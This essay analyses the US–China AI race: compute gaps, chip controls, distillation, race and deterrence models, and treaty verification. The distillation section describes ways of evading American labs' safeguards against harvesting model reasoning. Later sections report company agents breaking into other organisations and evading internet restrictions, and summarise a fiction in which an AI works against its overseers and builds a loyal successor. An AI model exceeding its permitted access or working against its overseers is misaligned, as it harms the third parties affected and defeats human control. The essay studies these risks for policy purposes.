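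At 3.25 months per doubling, 2 percent of compute is worth about three days. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, which would make 2 percent worth three to six days. He also considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such rules will follow. Ten rules that each added 10 percent to costs would cause a delay of about four and a half months. That would be a serious loss, but nobody is proposing anything like that. A compulsory wait causes a longer delay than these rules because it uses up time directly. A 90-day ban on all frontier work would delay progress by three months, though Amodei's version would cause less delay, since people could keep working without the new model's help.

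Decisions about selling chips affect America's lead far more than safety rules do. Alexander cites IFP's projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed the sales it was then considering. If those ratios lasted, they would give America a lead of about 16, 11 and 3 months, respectively. Allowing the sales could therefore shorten that lead by roughly eight months, compared with a few days for the safety rules.

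This makes Sacks's position hard to understand, because he was pushing to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while saying that every month counted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology, but Beijing has so far rejected the H200 chip.

### How tight are the controls?

China still gets much of its AI compute from American chips, despite America's efforts to restrict its access. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. According to IFP figures in Mint, renting from data centres abroad accounts for nearly a quarter of China's supply, and smuggling for another fifth. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

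Renting servers abroad was legal, though sometimes awkward. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

The Commerce Department's November rule is meant to end this. In guidance on 1 December, the department told some data centres already serving Chinese companies to get permission by 17 February 2027 if they want to continue. On 30 November, Nvidia said it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. Congress is considering further bills. According to VOA, a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that without any overseas compute, the company's major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months.

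If China lost all its rented and smuggled compute, it would have about 55 percent of its present supply. That would add roughly 2.8 months to the 13-month gap and raise the lead after copying to about 8 months. The real effect will probably be smaller at first, because smuggled chips are already in China, middlemen may find data centres in Japan or Kazakhstan, and companies such as Alibaba have large stockpiles. Startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are more exposed. American policy could also change. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, but thinks a middle path is more likely than either.

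American companies have also made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting data. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Outsiders haven't confirmed either figure, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new defences.

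ChinaTalk describes some of the ways Chinese companies can train on American models' output despite developers' safeguards. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Hiding a model's reasoning also protects coding less well than mathematics, because customers can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. Chinese companies can check the finished code and train on it.

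Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA he expects the measures against distillation to have an effect sooner, because they make it harder to refine existing models. Losing rented compute would do more damage to the large training runs that produce new flagship models.

If China could no longer copy American AI at all, American slowdowns would also stop slowing China. America would still be better off, because its lead would gradually grow towards 13 months. If it then lost six months of progress, it would be seven months ahead instead of 3.5.

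Anthropic claimed in its May paper that closing the loopholes might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower figure is plausible on IFP's numbers if distillation stops almost entirely. The upper figure is much harder to justify. If each doubling of America's compute advantage adds 3.25 months, a 24-month lead would require about 170 times China's compute, but the paper cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much. Anthropic may be assuming that companies with more chips also make discoveries faster and so pull further ahead each year.

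### What could change the arithmetic

China could solve its chip shortage, but it doesn't look close to doing so. Anthropic's paper cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. AI chips also need very fast memory. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun making a type that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the same Hindustan Times article on chip controls. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can handle long training runs. Alexander expects the shortage to last into the 2030s. If he is right, America would give up less by slowing down now than by slowing down later.

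Automated AI research is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to slow down. Suppose that at some level of ability AI makes research three times as fast, and that America reaches this level 6.5 months before China. In that time, America would make as much progress as it would in 19.5 months at today's pace. If it waited at that level instead, it would lose that gain, and China would catch up just as each month of research began to produce three times as much progress as it does now. Amodei says this speed-up has already begun across the industry.

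But automated researchers run on chips. A country with 16 times the compute could run 16 times as many of them, so China's research would probably speed up less than America's. Amodei's waiting period targets this stage because it's also when people are most likely to lose control. If AI tripled the pace of research, a 90-day wait could set America back by up to six months, because people working at the ordinary pace would make three months' progress instead of nine. America could probably stay ahead after one such wait, but perhaps not if every new model required one.

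Some critics think the debate pays too much attention to models. Bauschard doubts that a narrow lead in models decides much by itself, and also points to manufacturing, energy and engineering talent. Alexander thinks China is betting that slightly worse models running factories and drones will beat better ones that only answer questions.

If they are right, losing a few months of the lead in models matters less than Sacks suggests, so the objection weakens the case against pacing. The rules to worry about would be those that discourage ordinary organisations from using AI. Alexander's example is a Colorado law that would make schools, hospitals and other institutions assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. A law that slows only the frontier companies would still let American factories use existing models.

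### How carelessness gives the lead away

A careless company that gains a lead by hurrying can lose it in a day if China steals its model's weights. Distillation takes months and produces an imperfect copy, whereas the stolen weights are the finished model. China would still need chips to run the model, so it couldn't use a stolen AGI on the same scale as the American company could. But Chinese developers would have access to all the knowledge in the American model and could build on it.

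Anthropic is delaying its next model partly to better protect its weights. Diario TI reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Most of them may have been minor, but Anthropic had the best overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, so less careful companies probably have many too.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that six weeks of security work at every American developer would cut the chance of a theft from 30 percent to 10 percent, and that a theft would wipe out the lead. Without the work, the companies would have a 70 percent chance of keeping a 6.5-month lead, for an average lead of about 4.6 months. With it, they would have a 90 percent chance of keeping a 5.75-month lead, the table's figure for a six-week delay, for an average of about 5.2 months. On these assumptions, even someone who cares only about beating China should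 prefer the delay.

Some safety rules could lengthen America's lead. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they secure unreleased model weights. Alexander points out that the defences that stop an AI from hacking its way out of a data centre also keep out Chinese spies. Chip tracking, which safety advocates want for monitoring a future agreement, would also make chips harder to smuggle.

Companies can also be careless with the models they sell. Showing customers a model's full reasoning and barely checking who they are makes distillation easy, and rushing out each new model gives Chinese developers something newer to copy. Amodei doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough, because a single company that ignores the rules can endanger everyone. A single company can also undermine efforts to protect the American lead. If Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' reasoning but an American rival two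 months behind them doesn't, Chinese companies can distil the rival's model and lose only two months compared with distilling the leaders' models.

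## Does the rivalry itself make both projects more dangerous?

The rivalry probably makes both projects more dangerous. A lead makes people safer only if the leader uses it to be more careful, and a developer that fears its rival would rather use it to stay ahead. How much the danger grows depends on how close the race is and how much each side fears the other winning. A country that expects to lose might also attack out of fear before the race is over, which is a danger separate from careless engineering.

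### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of such a race. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

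A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity", a number between 0 and 1. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Someone who rates an American future at 1 and a CCP-run one at 0.4 has an enmity of 0.6 towards China.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. The follower can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which gives it almost that chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, it has a chance s of getting 1 − e, where e is its enmity. Overtaking therefore gains it nothing as long as

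s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e, where s is the leader's safety level, Δ is its lead and e is enmity. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

| Lead | Safety if enmity is 0.25 | Safety if enmity is 0.5 | Safety if enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
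| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both sides accept more risk when each fears the other's AGI more. With a lead of 0.2, increasing the enmity from 0.5 to 1 lowers the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 percent.

Both teams in the paper have the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. The leader cuts corners because the follower would otherwise take risks to overtake it. So if America is ahead, the safety of its AGI depends on how much China's leaders fear an American victory. Amodei's talk of undermining autocracies gives them more to fear, which on this model makes American developers less safe.

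Enmity is measured by comparing the loss from a rival winning with the loss from an AI takeover, so it also depends on how bad people think a takeover would be. If both governments came to believe that a takeover would be twice as great a loss as they had thought, their enmity would halve and the leader could be twice as safe.

### When rivals can watch each other

These results rest on strong assumptions. Every precaution in the model slows a team down, although real ones, such as protecting model weights, can help a leader stay ahead. The first AI permanently decides the outcome, so the loser never catches up. Each team also chooses its safety level only once and can't respond to what the other does.

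Under that last assumption, knowing more about the teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the model gives a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The chance rises to 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts more corners.

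In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop this assumption and get a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, and each sees what the other is doing. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can. When the best AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

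If the danger is low, each firm values growth more than safety, and both race. If it is very high, a firm gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing forever isn't stable. At levels in between, both firms may race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other.

In one of their examples in this middle range, both firms would rather go slowly, but neither wants to do it alone. If the firms start level, each firm's future profits are worth 0.40 when both keep pace with safety research and about 0.345 when both race. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival is determined to race.

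Secrecy makes things worse here. If firms can hide their newest models for a while, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before others react, and in the middle range a long enough delay makes pacing impossible. American companies create this kind of delay when they use new models internally for a long time. Timing also matters, because the leader prefers to keep racing if safety research has fallen too far behind.

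Fudenberg and Koh modelled profit-seeking companies, and say only that their results might also apply to America and China. A government that fears conquest may value a lead much more than a company does. Real competitors also have to guess how dangerous the race is, and if they wrongly believe the danger is low, they will race as though it were.

### The Manhattan Trap

People who want America to race usually believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that China's leaders know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude that if both beliefs are true, racing is self-defeating.

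If an American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, China has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. China's leaders wouldn't be racing if they didn't understand what was at stake, so America can't rely on their ignorance. America probably couldn't hide the project either, because the data centres would be too big. China might hold off if it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave America any time for safety work.

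The same beliefs make loss of control more likely. Only very fast improvement could give a decisive advantage, because rivals would have time to catch up with slow improvement, and fast improvement would leave people little time to work out how to control each new system. A machine that could defeat the Chinese army could presumably defeat the American one. Even if it obeyed, the few Americans in charge of it would have the same advantage over everyone else in the country.

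Katzke and Futerman therefore think America and China face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. (In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the other side does.) In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. Racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0, although their table swaps these two values. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will.

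They also give an example that goes against their argument. In their example, America is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If America stops, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. They reply that both governments would prefer an agreement to this situation, but that America's reasoning is sound until there is one.

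The strongest reply comes from Tan (2025), who argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, a disaster that would hit both sides equally has no effect on the decision to go first. Suppose a rival is about to switch on its AGI, and any AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance is 30 percent whether you go first or wait, so your choice affects only who is in charge if there is no disaster. Making the disaster ten times worse gives you no reason to wait, because waiting doesn't prevent it.

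Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which both sides rush ahead even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing. He finds that this region grows as the potential disaster gets worse, and he doubts that smaller accidents would stop the race.

His argument fails if waiting makes a disaster less likely. If there were an even chance that the rival would hold back too, waiting would cut the risk from 30 to 15 percent, and the size of the disaster would matter again. It would also matter if rushing raised the risk from 30 to 40 percent, as it does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Tan's reply is therefore strongest in the last weeks of a close race and weakest years earlier. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) studies the earlier choice and finds that cooperation becomes more stable when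 countries think the costs of AGI exceed the advantage of being first. Tan accepts that this result applies before a race begins.

America and China may not face the same dilemma, either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which each country can race, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its AI safe. A country that pauses can still win, but is less likely to if its rival races. The paper's formulas give how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the benefit of winning, before a country should pause. The table assumes that the loser gets nothing and that the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both countries race or both pause.

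| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal countries | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The leader | Always pauses | 1.4 |
| The laggard | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good, the leader should pause even though the laggard will keep racing. A pause could therefore be in an American government's own interest even if China gave nothing in return. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and its exact thresholds depend on guesses. But it makes sense that the side with less to lose from going slowly would slow down first.

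*AI 2027*, a 2025 work of fiction by Kokotajlo and colleagues, shows a leader facing this choice. An American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its newest AI is working against it, while a Chinese project is only about two months behind. In one ending, the people in charge keep using the AI because they fear losing to China. The AI builds a successor that is loyal to it, and a few years later the machines wipe out humanity. In the other ending, they restrict the AI, bring in outside researchers and build a system they can monitor. The company stays ahead partly because the government gives it other American companies' chips. Humanity survives, but a small committee ends up with enormous power. OpenBrain starts with the same two-month lead in both endings, though the story isn't evidence that either is likely.

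### Sabotage and war

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fear of a decisive advantage could restrain the race. A superintelligence would endanger a country's rivals if the country kept control of it, and everyone if it lost control, so rivals have good reason to sabotage the project in either case. If countries expect this, they can't count on finishing their own projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

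Sabotage could start quietly, with spies reading a company's internal messages, then corrupting its training data or making its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, hackers could openly attack the power plant or the cooling system that a data centre depends on. The last resort would be to bomb the building, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because satellites could easily spot it, and China wouldn't wait for it to succeed.

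They fear that without such a threat, officials would take extreme risks to avoid losing. During the Cold War, some Americans said "Better dead than Red". In an AI race, the same attitude could lead a government to accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of AI. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

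It's much less clear that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence needs clear red lines that other countries can monitor, and a credible ability and will to enforce them. Security at the leading AI projects would have to keep out criminals and terrorists while remaining weak enough for foreign governments to breach. Governments may also be too slow to develop the necessary methods of sabotage.

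Red lines are especially hard to draw for AI. Aerial photographs could show that there were missiles in Cuba, but a data centre that has begun to automate AI research may look the same as it did the week before, when it was answering customers' questions. A government could start a war over a harmless product if it attacks too early, or act too late if it waits for proof.

Past behaviour suggests that governments hesitate to attack dangerous opponents. America seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China tested its first bomb in 1964 without interference. Israel has bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and America has bombed Iran's, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons, whereas China and America both do. Covert sabotage is easier to imagine, but a saboteur who corrupts a training run may damage the AI's safety training instead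 of its abilities.

A threat also achieves little unless the other side gains something by complying. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that deterrence requires credible restraint towards an opponent who cooperates as well as a credible threat against one who doesn't. Suppose America told China to stop its most advanced project or lose its data centres. If China's leaders expected America to dominate them anyway, they would have little reason to stop.

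Sabotage could still delay a superintelligence, and the delay might be valuable. But the evidence that countries could sabotage each other is much stronger than the evidence that the threat would produce a stable stalemate. Even if the threat worked for a while, each side would have a strong incentive to hide its most advanced work, which would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the work was safe.

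### Promises and pauses

In 2026, the companies' behaviour both supported and contradicted the idea that competition reduces caution. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that promise in its new policy of February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a developer's safety depends on its lead. The policy change is also an unusually clear example of competition weakening a commitment, since Anthropic had the best grade in the safety index.

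Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work anyway, after both discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer. In September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused all other tool-use training of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

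Neither company waited for its competitors or China to stop first, which the simplest race models wouldn't predict. But OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, less than a tenth of a 6.5-month lead, so it had little effect on the race with China. Shelving a flagship product was a bigger sacrifice.

Tan's argument suggests why the companies acted. A catastrophe that hits everyone may not deter a company from going first, but an accident that hurts that company can. OpenAI and Anthropic risked lawsuits, investigations and lost customers if their agents broke into anyone else's systems. This is why Tan recommends making developers bear more of the cost of unsafe AI. The pauses are good evidence that companies will slow down after an embarrassing accident, but weaker evidence that they would do so before an unforeseen catastrophe.

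The US government took the opposite approach. In late September, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and he has used the race with China to justify refusing to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* argues that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race, so Chinese leaders have more reason to hurry if they believe him. But his government is willing to sell China H200 chips, which suggests that fear of China isn't his only reason for leaving the industry alone.

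### Are American rivals the bigger problem?

The race model can help compare the pressure from China with that from other American companies. If a leader has several rivals with different levels of enmity, it has to avoid being overtaken by any of them. Its safety precautions are therefore limited by the rival with the smallest ratio of lead to enmity.

Suppose an American company is one month ahead of its closest American competitor and seven months ahead of its closest Chinese one. The American competitor limits the leader's safety work more, unless the leader minds losing to it less than a seventh as much as losing to the Chinese one. The leader probably minds losing to an American competitor a great deal, because a company that loses its customers and best researchers to Google isn't much better off than one that loses them to DeepSeek, even if its managers would much rather live in a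 world run by Google.

Competition between American companies has already led them to rush. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when Chinese chatbots were no threat to it. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks. In February 2023, Google, afraid of OpenAI and Microsoft rather than the CCP, hurried to announce a rival called Bard. Bard made a factual error in its own advertisement, and the company's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. Abraham and colleagues report that Google co-founder Sergey Brin more recently urged the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

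The number of competitors matters as well. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where nobody knows anyone's capability, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent, if enmity is 1 and capabilities are again between 0 and 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects had no realistic chance of winning, but several American companies have one.

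China's main effect on American safety may therefore be indirect. American companies constantly put each other under pressure, and Congress could relieve it by making them all follow the same rules, but the most common argument against doing so is the threat from China.

American companies also justify racing one another with a version of the argument for racing China. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general form as "if we don't build it, they will", where "they" can be DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI as well as China. A careful company says it must stay at the frontier because otherwise a careless one will get there first.

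This argument has helped create much of the competition. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google with AGI. In 2021, former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and later fell out with it, started xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative. The founders of all three companies were worried about the race but added to it, and one of the companies now has an F for safety.

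The argument can still be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company would win unopposed and have a 40 percent chance of losing control. A careful company then enters the race and has an even chance of winning and, if it wins, a 25 percent chance of losing control. The competition makes the careless company rush, which raises its risk to 50 percent. The overall risk falls slightly, to 37.5 percent. But if competition also raises the careful company's risk to 35 percent, the overall risk is 42.5 percent, and the world would have been safer if the careful company had stayed out.

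So the case for a careful company depends on how much of its caution it keeps while competing. The large gap between Anthropic's and xAI's grades suggests that a company can keep a good deal, though Anthropic's weaker promise suggests that some is lost. A company that judges itself only against its most reckless competitor can also skip many precautions and still call itself careful.

A careful company can also influence its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh note that after Amodei called for a slower pace, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back international work on pacing. But a company can agree with an essay without giving anything up. Its response to rules that applied to every company would be a better test of its motives, because a company that races only because its competitors do should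 welcome a law that slows them all down, while one that wants to win should oppose it.

Amodei has asked for such a law. Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies from new competitors, so a company's support for regulation doesn't prove its motives are pure. But the law would still give American companies a way out of their contest, whatever their motives. It wouldn't apply to Alibaba and DeepSeek, which would face no similar limits unless Beijing imposed them.

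## Can the two governments limit the danger without trusting each other?

Neither government has much reason to take the other's word. China has kept its promises best when foreigners could measure what it was doing, and America has walked out of a deal that the other side was keeping. But an agreement that limited Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as American companies can work without trust if it meets three conditions. Both governments must prefer holding back together to racing, each must have a good chance of catching the other if it cheats, and the response must come before the cheater has benefited from it.

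Inspections can deter cheating even if they might miss it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 10 by cheating successfully and lose 5 if inspectors caught it in time. The government should then expect to lose by cheating if inspectors have more than a two in three chance of catching it in time.

### What each side could see

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, so it is easier to monitor than most software development. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually check large AI projects in six largely independent ways. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. They warned that engineers have yet to build or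 stress-test some of this technology.

The simplest check is to count the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a register could record each chip's serial number and owner as it leaves the factory. Inspectors would ask to see a random sample. If a country had secretly moved 5 percent of its registered chips, a sample of 100 would include at least one missing chip 99.4 percent of the time.

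Timing a chip's replies can also help inspectors verify its location. A server in a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. If a chip that should be in Singapore were in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, its reply would take at least 30 milliseconds. Nvidia says it has already deployed tracking technology. A cheat could take the chips offline, but inspectors would then know they were missing.

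A register would not include chips that were never recorded, such as those already smuggled into China. By one estimate, the smuggled chips draw 1.5 gigawatts. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, that would be about a million chips. Beijing would also have to allow Huawei's chips to be counted at Chinese factories. Both governments would have to reveal how much computing power they have and where it is, including any military sites.

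Inspecting data centres would need more permission but little new technology. Satellites can already spot large sites from their cooling equipment and power lines. On the ground, inspectors could count the chips and check whether the cables connecting them are fast enough to train a large model together. Chips that answer customers' questions don't need such fast connections because they can work in small separate groups. But inspectors who only look at the hardware can't tell what it is computing, and they would miss small or hidden sites. The visits would also reveal the layout of buildings that the other country might want to sabotage.

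Inspectors need records from the developer to check a training run itself. The developer could save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code it used between them. Inspectors would pick an interval at random, repeat the training on a computer they trust, and see whether they got the same model. Small rounding differences between chips make an exact match difficult, so the test has to allow some error, which a dishonest developer could try to exploit.

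Training that rewards a model for good answers is harder to check, because it looks a lot like ordinary use by customers. The records would also contain a company's most valuable secrets, including the model's weights. A sealed computer that both countries had helped to build could compare the records and report only whether they matched. This is the least ready of these methods. Researchers have tested parts of it on small models, but nobody has shown that it works on a frontier model when the developer is trying to cheat.

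Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared projects. Western agencies found Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, which Iran was building inside a mountain, and three governments exposed it in September 2009. For AI, agencies could watch for unexplained power lines, large purchases of cooling equipment, or leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. They already do this kind of work, and it doesn't need the other side's consent. But they could easily miss a forbidden training run inside a legal data centre, and a government that publishes its evidence may expose an informant. China would also find it easier to watch America than America would to watch China, because American journalists, planning records and disgruntled employees reveal a lot.

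No single verification method is enough, because someone could hide chips from a register or disguise a training run from inspectors. To evade all the methods together, they would have to do both and also keep thousands of people quiet.

### How long would a hidden project need?

Suppose both countries agree to stop training frontier models, and one secretly tries to match a model that took 10^27 operations to train. It has 10,000 hidden chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 does in practice. Together they do 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the training would take 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or 7.9 years.

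Better methods would shorten this. The last column assumes that they make each chip three times as productive every year.

| Hidden chips | Power | Time to catch up with today's methods | Time with improving methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 79 years | 4.1 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 7.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 9.5 months | 6.8 months |

A small hidden site is therefore not very dangerous at first, while a large one is dangerous but uses as much electricity as a small city. But if research continues, even 1,000 chips become a problem within a few years. An agreement that limited chips would have to lower its limits over time or restrict research as well. The example also assumes the cheat starts from nothing, whereas a project that stole a finished model could skip most of the work.

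Negotiators used this kind of calculation in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. They designed the deal to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to react.

The time available for a response depends on who is cheating. Suppose America has a million chips it could switch back to training, and China has a sixteenth as many, in line with the estimated gap between their top developers. America could complete 10^27 operations in 29 days. If it discovered a Chinese site with 100,000 chips a month before that site finished its training run, America could still finish first. With a 10 percent chance of finding the site each month, America would have about a 59 percent chance of finding it in time. That is slightly below the two in three needed in the earlier example, but a site of that size should be easier to find.

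China would need 15 months to complete the same training run. If America secretly used 100,000 chips, it would finish in 9.5 months, so China would lose even if it discovered the project the day it began. Inspections alone would therefore protect America much better than they would protect China. To reassure Beijing, Washington might have to disable or seal some of its chips so that it couldn't restart quickly.

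Restarting is also a bad response, because it brings back the race the agreement was supposed to prevent. Cutting off chips or trade would be safer if it hurt the cheating country enough. Both governments would want to agree on these penalties in advance, since a country that has just discovered a secret AGI project is unlikely to respond calmly.

### One treaty with inspectors and one without

In 1987 America and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors from each country watched the other's missiles being destroyed and visited its bases at short notice.

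A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made a now-banned missile and still made a permitted one. Part of the permitted missile looked much like part of the banned one from the outside, so up to 30 Americans lived near the factory and checked what came out of its gates, using an X-ray machine on containers big enough to hold the banned missile. They could tell the two apart without learning everything about the permitted one. A sealed computer that compares training records would likewise let inspectors check AI training without learning everything about it.

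The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. America later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, starting in 2008, and left the treaty in 2019. This suggests that the inspections had done much to keep the two countries in compliance, although relations between them had also worsened.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. America had given up its own biological weapons, but with no inspections to confirm this, many Soviet officials assumed that it was cheating too.

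A frontier AI project is currently more like a missile factory than a biological laboratory, because it is big and needs equipment that few companies can make. But it is harder to control than a missile factory. Someone could promise to delete a model's weights and keep a copy on a few hard drives, which isn't possible with a missile. The same chips can train an AGI or run a bank's chatbot, so a total ban like the one on missiles would be very expensive. Better methods also let smaller sites do the same work, so AI projects become more like biological laboratories each year. And private companies own most of the equipment, so the two governments would be negotiating over property that isn't theirs.

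### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far, the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents. They haven't agreed to limit what anyone builds.

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reports that they discussed risks and rules and that China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

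Trump and Xi went a little further in Washington in September 2026. The governments set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a channel for "SI incidents", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is almost the same but says "AI" where the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but didn't adopt it.

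Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks. They held a first session in September, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Combining trade and AI could help, because each side can offer trade concessions in return for safety measures, but a quarrel over tariffs could also end the talks on AI.

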